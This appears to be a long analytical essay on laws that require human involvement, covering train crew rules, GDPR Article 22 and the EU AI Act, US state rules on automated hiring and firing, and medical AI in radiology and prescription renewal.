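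The 7 and L lines, and parts of several others, have signalling that can run trains with very little human help, which would allow smaller crews. In 2005 the MTA tried running L trains without conductors at quiet times, but an arbitrator ruled that this broke the contract. *Memo of Opposition* (2026), by the watchdog Reinvent Albany and other groups, puts investment in signals at $5.0 billion in the 2020–24 capital programme and $5.4 billion in the next. The groups worry that the MTA will not get the full benefit of this spending if it has to keep two people on every train.

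They also say that 94% of trains in the world's major transit systems have one operator or none on board. This shows that smaller crews are normal elsewhere, but not that every New York line is ready for them. Some of the city's trains are about 600 feet long, and a lone operator would need to see every door before leaving.

In 2025 the state legislature passed a bill to require two people on every subway train, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it. World Journal puts the bill's cost at about $10 million, to add conductors to the shuttles and quiet weekend services that run without them. This estimate has the same weakness as the FRA's, because it leaves out the savings the MTA might otherwise have made by cutting conductors it already employs. The full $400 million would be too high an estimate of those savings, because the contract protects the jobs for now and the MTA would probably have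 to pay the union to give them up.

The union tried again in 2026, expecting the MTA to seek more one-person trains in the next contract talks. A new bill, S9586 in the Senate and A10706 in the Assembly, would require a conductor as well as a driver on every train. Reinvent Albany and its allies urged legislators in June to vote against it.

The union's poll of 1,517 riders found that 87% supported a law requiring two-person crews, while 61% opposed one-person operation across the system. At least 26% therefore supported the law without saying they opposed one-person operation, so some of the support for the law may be weak.

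The May 2026 strike on the Long Island Rail Road, the MTA's commuter railway, shows why the MTA might not push hard in those talks. Workers refused to negotiate over work rules, and the deal that ended the strike does not appear to have changed those rules much, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Tuesday's Headlines* (2026). The state comptroller estimated that the strike cost the region's economy $61 million a day. At that rate, a week on strike costs the region about as much as the subway's conductors cost in a year. A successful deal would save money every year, but voters are more likely to notice the disruption that comes first.

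### How each cause ends

The easiest way to identify why a crew member remains on a train is to find a similar train that runs without one. New York's shuttles run without conductors, so state law does not currently require one on every train. The L line kept its conductors after it got modern signalling, which suggests that the reason is the labour contract. Several reasons can apply at once, as on the large American freight railways, and the crew member then stays until none of them applies.

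Installed equipment stops being an obstacle when the owner pays to replace it. Replacement took about seven years on Paris line 1, but the Victoria line has kept its operators for 58 years. The best opportunity comes when the trains and signals need replacing at about the same time. If the signals have 20 years left when the trains need replacing, the owner will probably buy new trains with cabs, and those may last another 35 years.

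An employer can remove a contract requirement by negotiating, usually in return for money or guaranteed jobs. The requirement can outlast the contract's expiry date. New York law generally keeps the terms of an expired public-sector contract in force until the two sides agree on a new one, and federal law has a similar effect on the railways.

American railways kept firemen on diesel locomotives for decades, although firemen had tended the boiler on steam engines and diesels had no boiler fire to tend. A national agreement in 1937 put firemen on all but the lightest diesels. Congress imposed arbitration in 1963, which let the railways cut many of the jobs, but the unions kept fighting. In 1972 the two sides agreed to let the remaining jobs disappear as people left or retired.

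Statutes can last even longer. In 1907 Arkansas required six people on most long freight trains, including a fireman and three brakemen. The US Supreme Court upheld that law in 1968, long after diesels had replaced steam. Voters in Washington state had repealed a similar law in 1966. Both laws stayed in force after the technology changed because someone had to win a vote to repeal them.

The FRA's two-person requirement is easier to reverse because it is an agency rule, which a new administration could start to repeal without Congress. Congress has declined to set a minimum crew size, according to *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation 2-1* by the National Taxpayers Union, which filed a brief supporting the railways. The FRA took three years to abandon its first proposal and just under two to turn its second into a rule, so a repeal might take two or three years plus any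 time in court. The FRA would also have to give better reasons than it gave in 2019.

New York's conductors would be harder to remove if the 2026 bill became law. The MTA would then have to employ a conductor on every train until the legislature changed the law, even if the union agreed to one-person trains.

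## Laws that require a person in decisions about people

While railway crew laws keep a worker on the train, data protection and AI laws require human involvement to protect the people affected by a decision, such as job applicants, borrowers or drivers who work through an app. These laws differ on whether a person must take part before the decision or only after a complaint, and on how much that person must do.

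### Europe's rule against purely automated decisions

France passed the first such rule in January 1978, four years after *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. The new data law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile of them, but government offices and companies could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for the decision. Later laws copied the weaker rule for offices and companies, which is open to the button-clicking that Green describes.

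The EU adopted a similar rule in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. It covered decisions that significantly affected people and relied solely on automated processing to evaluate things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. When the European Commission explained its proposal in 1992, it worried that a computer's answer would look so objective that officials would give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. That describes automation bias well, but the directive's wording did not clearly cover an official who followed the computer every time.

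The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that software alone makes and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

An organisation may fully automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

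Under the exceptions, a human therefore steps in after the decision instead of before it, and only for people who ask. In Baum and Laux's terms, this replaces a gate with a switch. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto find it unclear why such an intervention should make the decision legitimate. It might correct errors or just be symbolic.

### What counts as a human decision

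Europe's data protection authorities say in joint guidelines that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Courts have since applied this standard to companies that did have people somewhere in the process.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which estimates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a woman credit after getting her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

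Without this ruling, perhaps neither company would have owed her an explanation of the score. The lender made the formal decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing. The court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so people don't have to object before it protects them. But the court set no threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that follows the score 99% of the time probably draws strongly on it, but it's hard to say whether a bank that follows it 70% of the time does.

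In February 2025 the same court ruled in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people can demand an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for suspected fraud and said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the review was not much more than a symbolic act, because Uber had not shown how qualified the reviewers were and nobody had given the drivers a hearing. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court found that the fraud scores and earnings profiles the company's software assigned to drivers involved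 automated decisions.

Uber claimed that people had made the decisions, but it lost because it couldn't show what they had done. The court didn't need proof that the reviewers had ignored the files. An employer that relies on human review therefore needs records made at the time of the decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. Uber's software had suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber also broke the rules by failing to tell drivers about the automated decisions, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026). Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine (The Next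 Web, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*).

Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions. The fine shows that leaving people out altogether can be very expensive. Other companies can learn less from it about how good a reviewer has to be, because the authority found no reviewer to assess.

The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for platform workers. Under a directive that member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement, a human being must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, with no exception for consent or contracts. A court may still have to decide whether a particular person made the decision or just approved the system's output without considering it.

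### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The GDPR focuses on the decision. The EU's AI Act focuses on the product, and requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to make human oversight possible. High-risk systems include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* goes through Article 14, which lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

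- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Most of this list describes ways to stop the system, which can act unless the overseer objects. The list covers the overseer's abilities and the system's design, so a company could give staff every tool on it without finding out how many errors they catch. Schwemer and Koivisto complain that the Act assumes almost superhuman overseers.

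It is also surprisingly unclear whether the Act requires anyone to do the overseeing. The builder must make oversight possible, and the company that uses the system must follow the builder's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Read literally, this could mean that the people must be qualified only if the company chooses to have any. *In Principle* rejects that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the Act, and because the instructions must describe the oversight measures. The paper's interpretation is more convincing, but the Act should have stated the duty explicitly.

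Nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a watchlist, unless at least two competent and trained people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work, which includes many of the settings where the check would be most useful.

If each reviewer wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9%. But two people who look at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's error 80% of the time, 24% of false matches still get through, so paying a second reviewer achieves very little. Giving the reviewers different evidence would prevent more errors than adding a third person.

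The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody has told companies how to carry out the oversight or who should do it. The delay gives regulators time to provide that guidance, and leaves Article 22 as the main European rule on automated hiring until December 2027.

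### Britain permits what Europe bans

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, without needing one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data.

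The Act also says that a decision is solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify what counts. Britain now has a better statutory definition of human involvement but requires it less often. Under the EU's rule, a company might add a fake reviewer to get around a ban, but a British company can usually leave the reviewer out and handle complaints instead.

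### Colorado and California

Colorado's law applies from 1 January 2027 to software used in employment, lending, housing, insurance and several other fields. It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), the law covers software only if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

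An employer could easily say that its recruiters look at the score but make up their own minds. The state's Department of Law anticipated this in rules it adopted on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the relevant parts. If a tool scores, ranks or recommends a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, Colorado presumes that it materially influenced the result. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker:

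- independently reviewed substantial information besides the software's output
- had the time reasonably needed to do so
- had the authority and expertise to carry out the review
- reached a decision that was inconsistent with the output

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who interviews every candidate, looks at samples of their work and sees their scores. Colorado still presumes that the scores influenced the decision, but this manager can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

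An employer that loses this argument must follow the law's requirements, but the loss does not by itself mean that it discriminated or broke the law. The employer must give notice that it uses the tool, explain a rejection within 30 days, and offer a human review on request. It must complete the review within 45 days, without help from AI. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026).

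An employer can refuse a review that would not be "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists harm to the person, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff among the relevant factors. The employer must support its refusal with specific evidence. Colorado, like the Amsterdam court, therefore requires the organisation to prove its account of what people did.

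Enforcement may be slow. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in court. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

California's legislature first passed a bill covering nearly every employment decision, including hiring, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he called it "overly broad" and objected to requiring notices for even harmless tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947, which covers only discipline and firing. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that it also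 excludes independent contractors, whom the vetoed bill would have protected. SB 947 therefore does not protect app-based drivers whom California law treats as contractors.

From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire an employee. If it relies "primarily" on software, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer must drop the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) does not define "primarily". But if someone shows that the employer used software for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

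The corroboration can be weak. A manager may use the same data the software used, so if the data wrongly show that a warehouse worker was idle for an hour, rechecking them could just confirm the error. A witness or a personnel file would be a better check. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, far less than most employers would pay to defend a dismissal in court, although a court can also award damages.

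### An applicant ranked 212th of 300

Suppose 300 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and the employer interviews 20. A recruiter opens the entry for the applicant ranked 212th, sees the rank beside her CV, and rejects her after eight seconds. Different laws treat this case quite differently.

| Law | Does it cover the rejection? | What must the employer do? | What would show real review? |
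|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the recruiter's role was only symbolic | Stop, or rely on an exception and offer the required safeguards | What the recruiter read, and whether they had the competence and authority to advance her |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, because software that ranks applicants is high-risk | Assign a trained overseer who can disregard the ranking | Training records, the recruiter's instructions and a working way to override |
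| UK law | Yes, if there was no meaningful human involvement | Tell her, and let her respond, contest the result and get human intervention | Much the same as under the GDPR |
| Colorado law | Presumably, because the recruiter saw her rank | Give notice, explain the rejection and offer human review where commercially reasonable | Other material the recruiter studied, the time spent, and their authority and expertise |
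| California's SB 947 | No, because it covers only discipline and firing | Nothing under this law | For a firing, a manager's notes on independent evidence |

In California, she might instead use the state privacy agency's rules, which the law firm Seyfarth describes as requiring opt-out rights when technology replaces human decisions about employment. Using them would also lead to an argument about whether the recruiter took any part in the decision.

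A European employer would struggle to use the contract exception here. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, a company with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, but people can read 300 applications themselves. Consent is also doubtful when applicants fear that refusing will lose them the job. The employer's best defence is therefore that the recruiter made the decision.

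Eight seconds makes that hard to believe, but doesn't disprove it. A 2018 study by the job site Ladders found that recruiters first looked at a CV for an average of 7.4 seconds, with no ranking to follow. A competent recruiter could reject her in three seconds if the job requires a nursing licence and she has none, but could not weigh up ten years of varied experience in eight. The employer would need a record of the reason, written at the time and specific to her.

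Her rank also matters. Recruiters who work down a list until they have 20 interviews never seriously consider the applicant ranked 212th, even if the policy gives them discretion to do so. The employer could check past vacancies to see how often anyone in the bottom third got an interview. If it never happened in 2,000 cases, a court might well find that the recruiters drew strongly on the ranking, although perhaps none of those applicants was suitable.

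A better test would use old applications from closed vacancies. The employer could take 200 CVs that the software had ranked near the bottom, show recruiters half with their real ranks and half with false ranks near the top, and ask whom they would interview. If recruiters chose 3% of the first group and 35% of the second, most of the second group's selections would be due to the false ranks. None of these laws requires such a test, but a regulator would learn more from it than from a policy document.

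Counting how often recruiters disagree with the software is less useful. Hennis suggests reviewers should depart from the system's proposal often enough to prove they can, and Colorado accepts an inconsistent decision as evidence. But a recruiter can advance a few low-ranked applicants for show. A better record would also include why the recruiter disagreed and how the applicant did afterwards.

### Review everyone, or wait for complaints?

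Reading all 300 applications properly, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours, compared with 40 minutes at eight seconds each. In Colorado, an employer that does the 25 hours of work can probably rebut the presumption and avoid the law's other duties. If it instead lets the software reject 280 people, and 5% of them ask for a human review that takes half an hour, the reviews take seven hours in total. Even with some extra time for the notices, reviewing only on request takes much less time than reading every application properly, and the same is true in Britain.

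These laws may therefore keep few people making initial decisions. They will keep some people to handle appeals, and the number will depend on how many applicants complain. This resembles Waymo's remote help, except that the rejected applicant, rather than the system, has to notice that something has gone wrong.

Appeals will also correct few mistakes. If 20 of the 280 rejections are wrong and 5% of the wrongly rejected applicants ask for a review, one of the 20 will get it. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors would fix 0.4 mistakes on average. Wrongly rejected applicants may ask for reviews more often than others, and a few requests can reveal a fault that affects everyone. But the employer would have to look for that fault, and reviewing one person's file does not require it to do so.

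### The case for a human decision, and the case against

Supporters of a right to a human decision usually argue that it protects people's dignity, gives them an explanation they can dispute, and lets them appeal to someone who can change the result.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined these arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found that none justifies a general right. People can be less accurate than machines. They are not transparent either, since the reasons a judge gives may have little to do with the real cause of the decision. Many human decisions also give the person affected no chance to speak. Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Roughly, a calibrated system's predictions match what happens. For example, of the people it gives a 20% chance of missing a court date, about 20% miss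 it. The proposed right also covers fair procedure, privacy and discrimination.

Orly Lobel, of the University of San Diego, argues in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023) that lawmakers compare AI with an ideal instead of with the people who would otherwise decide. She thinks people should sometimes have a right to an automated decision, with no human involved, where the machine does better than a person would.

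Hiring provides some good evidence against requiring human discretion. In a 2004 American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs, and those with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls than similar CVs with Black-sounding names. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Workers stayed about 15% longer after testing began, and managers who overruled the test results more often made worse hires on average. A law that forced these managers to use more discretion would probably have harmed their employers, and perhaps some applicants too.

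But software can learn the same prejudices. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Lobel's supporters can reply that Amazon was at least able to find the problem. An employer can run thousands of altered CVs through a program overnight, which it can't do with a recruiter. This helps only if somebody runs the test and has a reason to act on the results.

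Huq's alternative has a practical difficulty in hiring. An employer learns how well the people it hires perform but almost never how the others would have done, so it can't easily check whether the software was right about the applicant ranked 212th. The Hoffman study has a similar limit, since it could follow only the people the firms hired. Huq was also writing mainly about government decisions. A rejected applicant has no access to a private company's data, so regulators or auditors would have to enforce the right Huq proposes.

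The critics are mostly right that explanation and appeal don't require a person to make the first decision. The Austrian phone case shows that a court can order a company to explain an automated decision, and a company can add a human appeal to almost any decision. These rights would probably help an applicant more than an eight-second glance from a recruiter who leaves no record.

The argument from dignity is harder to answer, because making the machine more accurate does not address it. But it only supports requiring a person who gives the case real attention, which means reading the application rather than just clicking "reject". It is also stronger for a prison sentence or dismissal than for the first cut among 300 applicants, most of whom would get very little attention from anyone. There is a good case for requiring a person where the stakes are high and the cases few, and, in bulk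 screening, for testing the software and paying for proper appeals.

### Who defends the requirement

Laws that require a person in decisions about people have so far been much less stable than the statutes that kept unnecessary firemen on American trains for decades. Britain dropped the EU's general ban seven years after it took effect. The EU postponed its AI Act duties before they started. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could automate a contract decision even where a person could make it. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before its requirements took effect.

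One likely reason is that the people these laws protect are not organised. Train crews have a union, know that their jobs are at stake and can strike. Employers know what compliance costs them, but rejected applicants often don't know that software ranked them. They also don't know one another and have usually moved on to the next application.

California's two bills fit this pattern. The version that covered hiring and contractors failed, and the one that passed covers employees who face discipline or dismissal, many of whom have unions. SB 947 lets a union waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers from management by algorithm, so the union can use the waiver in bargaining. If these requirements survive because organised groups support them, a person will probably remain involved in decisions to fire people for longer than in decisions about whom to interview.

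## Medicine: licences, liability and payment

Unlike rejected job applicants, doctors have organisations to defend their role in decisions. Laws reserve many medical acts for people with a licence, courts hold doctors responsible for careless mistakes, and insurers often pay only if a doctor did the work. Any of these can keep a doctor in place after a machine can do the task, but they only partly explain why doctors remain in radiology, the best-known case.

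### Hinton's forecast

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, although The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten.

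Ten years later, hospitals have many AI tools to choose from, yet radiologists are scarce and expensive. By mid-2025 the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had listed more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports an official projection that American radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists found that demand for CT and MRI scans rose by 8% in 2024 while the workforce grew by 4.7%.

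Hinton has since said he was talking only about image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Some systems now beat radiologists at particular reading tasks, so his claim about machines has held up better than his advice about training. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school. If nobody had started training after 2016, the country, which gains roughly 1,000 new radiologists a year, would now have about 5,000 fewer.

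### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2013 study in Vancouver found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and the rest on tasks like supervising scans, advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. These other tasks help explain why the job survived, but not why it grew.

Rising demand can explain the growth. Suppose AI halves the time a department spends reading images, which cuts its total work by 18%. If demand grows by 8% a year and the other work grows with it, the department is back to its original workload in less than three years.

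Early systems also did worse outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained software to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that it did significantly worse at other hospitals in three out of five comparisons. It had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Developers can reduce this problem by training and testing on more varied images, so the problem should protect radiologists from automation less over time.

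Radiologists still have to check images that machines read well, and *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests three legal and financial reasons. Customers can't legally hire anyone but a radiologist, a competitor willing to break that rule would still have to pay one, and anyone who replaced a radiologist would probably be sued. The post does not measure how much each reason matters. Payment per scan can't be essential, because Britain's National Health Service mostly pays its radiologists salaries and relies on them just as heavily.

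### MASAI and the second reader

Breast-screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that only one radiologist needs to read.

Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. It also sorted the mammograms into single or double reading and helped radiologists detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

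The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers (338, compared with 262 in the other group), according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore looked at interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers include some that the radiologists missed.

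HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or about 82 women compared with 93. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and they succeeded. A difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. False alarms were no more common with AI. According to epocrates, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

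At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. Going from two readers to one can remove at most half of the readings, and MASAI removed 44%. Any further large saving would require letting the software clear some women by itself, which the trial did not test.

American clinics can't save much this way, because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram. Federal rules also require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, so a clinic could not remove its last reader even if a trial supported it.

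### How a licence reserves an act

Medical licensing laws typically define the practice of medicine to include diagnosis and prescribing, and make it illegal without a licence. A board grants licences and can revoke them. These laws assume the licence holder is human, as Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's note, points out, so software can't comply with them by doing the job well.

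An owner can get around this by having a licensed person sign the machine's work, which is legal but may become oversight in name only. The state can also change or suspend the rule.

Some laws protect only a professional title, so a forecaster should check whether a law also restricts who can do the work. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. A hospital there can't call its software a nurse, but this rule alone doesn't stop the hospital from giving the software some of a nurse's work.

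### Following or overriding the machine

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must generally show that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonably competent colleague would have provided, and that this caused the harm. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen (2019) applied this standard to doctors who use AI. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation of an unusual treatment may be liable if it harms the patient, but one who rejects the recommendation and gives standard care is usually not liable, even if the AI was right.

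The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value when its advice is better than their own judgment. This could change if using AI becomes part of standard care, because ignoring it might then be negligent.

Juries may already be moving in that direction. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the American public to judge a hypothetical radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 73% when an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so their verdicts may differ from these results. But a radiologist who expects to be judged this way has a reason to defer to the AI, which makes the radiologist less useful as a check on it.

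Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives a medical example of the problem Bainbridge described. A hospital buys AI because it detects tumours from patterns people can't see, then makes a doctor responsible for checking it.

Removing the doctor also removes someone the patient can sue, who is normally insured. The hospital or the software company then has to accept the risk, and an insurer has to agree to cover it. But some American insurers have begun to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI.

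### What a payment code pays for

American insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to codes that each describe a service. For most scans, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays one amount for taking the images and another for a doctor's interpretation.

Suppose the fee for interpreting a scan is $40, a radiologist's time costs $30 and an AI reading costs $5. A clinic that uses the radiologist earns $10 per scan. If it uses only the AI, its costs fall by $25, but it loses $5 per scan because it gets no fee unless a doctor interprets the image.

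A hospital with a fixed annual budget would keep the $25. The American clinic would gain from removing the doctor only if a new billing code paid more than $15 for an AI reading. Insurers can therefore keep a doctor in place by not creating that code, even without a rule that mentions automation.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software now called LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in a year. No specialist checks the result. In the main trial, which enrolled 900 people, the software correctly identified 87% of those with the disease and 91% of those without it.

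The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It excludes people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, who should see a specialist. The manufacturer accepts liability for the software's diagnosis and carries malpractice insurance. A payment code for automated eye tests followed in 2021, and Medicare set a national price of about $45 the next year.

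The FDA has since authorised two competing products, but Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 insurance claims for these tests up to June 2023, in a country with more than 30 million diabetics. The licence, liability and payment problems all had answers by then, so something else was slowing adoption, likely the cost of the camera and the trouble of fitting a new test into a busy clinic.

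The test seems to reach people who would otherwise go without. In a trial with 164 young diabetics, who were outside the approved age range, everyone offered the AI test completed it within six months, compared with 22% of those told to visit an eye specialist. The software was mostly doing examinations that no doctor would have done, and it sent some of those patients to specialists. This may explain why eye doctors had less reason to oppose it than radiologists would have to oppose software that read scans in their place.

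### Normal chest X-rays in Europe

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its European safety certificate in 2022. It issues a report by itself only when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, and it sends every other image to a radiologist.

In Denmark, Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested an automated system for clearing normal X-rays on images from 1,529 hospital patients. The system missed only about ten of the 1,100 abnormal images, while radiologists had missed 28% of them in their original reports. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, so it would have correctly removed about one X-ray in 13 from the radiologists' work. A clinic with healthier patients could expect a larger share.

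The following year, the same group tested another company's software. When they allowed it to miss 2% of abnormal X-rays, it could clear about half of the normal ones. The amount of work it saves radiologists depends on how many missed abnormalities the hospital will accept.

The certificate lets Oxipit sell the product but doesn't determine who may report an X-ray. European radiation law makes a medical practitioner responsible for evaluating the result, and each country decides how to apply that rule. A hospital can still be liable for careless use, and the manufacturer for a defective product. New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, explicitly include software. Htin notes that when patients would find it excessively difficult to prove how an AI harmed them, the rules also let courts presume a causal link unless the developer disproves it.

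### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah went further in January 2026, when it allowed software to renew prescriptions, something state and federal laws normally let only licensed professionals do. A patient pays $4 and uses an AI system made by Doctronic. The system checks a database of past prescriptions, asks about side effects and other medicines, and can then send a renewal to a pharmacy. It covers about 190 drugs, but may not prescribe anything new, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

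Doctors employed by the company review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they reach the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the software is designed to work by itself and call a doctor when its own rules require it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every order in July.

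A 2024 state law allows the pilot by letting an office within Utah's Department of Commerce suspend rules for companies that want to test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains a promise not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. The licensing division also agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. A doctor's name can therefore appear on the prescription without the professional risk that usually gives a signature its value. The agreement lasts 12 months, and either side can end it at any time.

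The state's medical board learned of the pilot from the news. In April it called refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" and asked the state to suspend the programme, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The Department of Commerce refused because doctors were still checking every renewal. The board could not stop the pilot itself because the legislature had given another body the power to waive the rules.

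The state's main defence is that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes doctors who approve queues of refill requests with little review, and notes that pharmacists in most states can provide an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. The comparison is fair on convenience but weaker on safety. The memorandum acknowledges that recent test results are most informative in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It also says that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but asks for blood tests for several drugs still on it.

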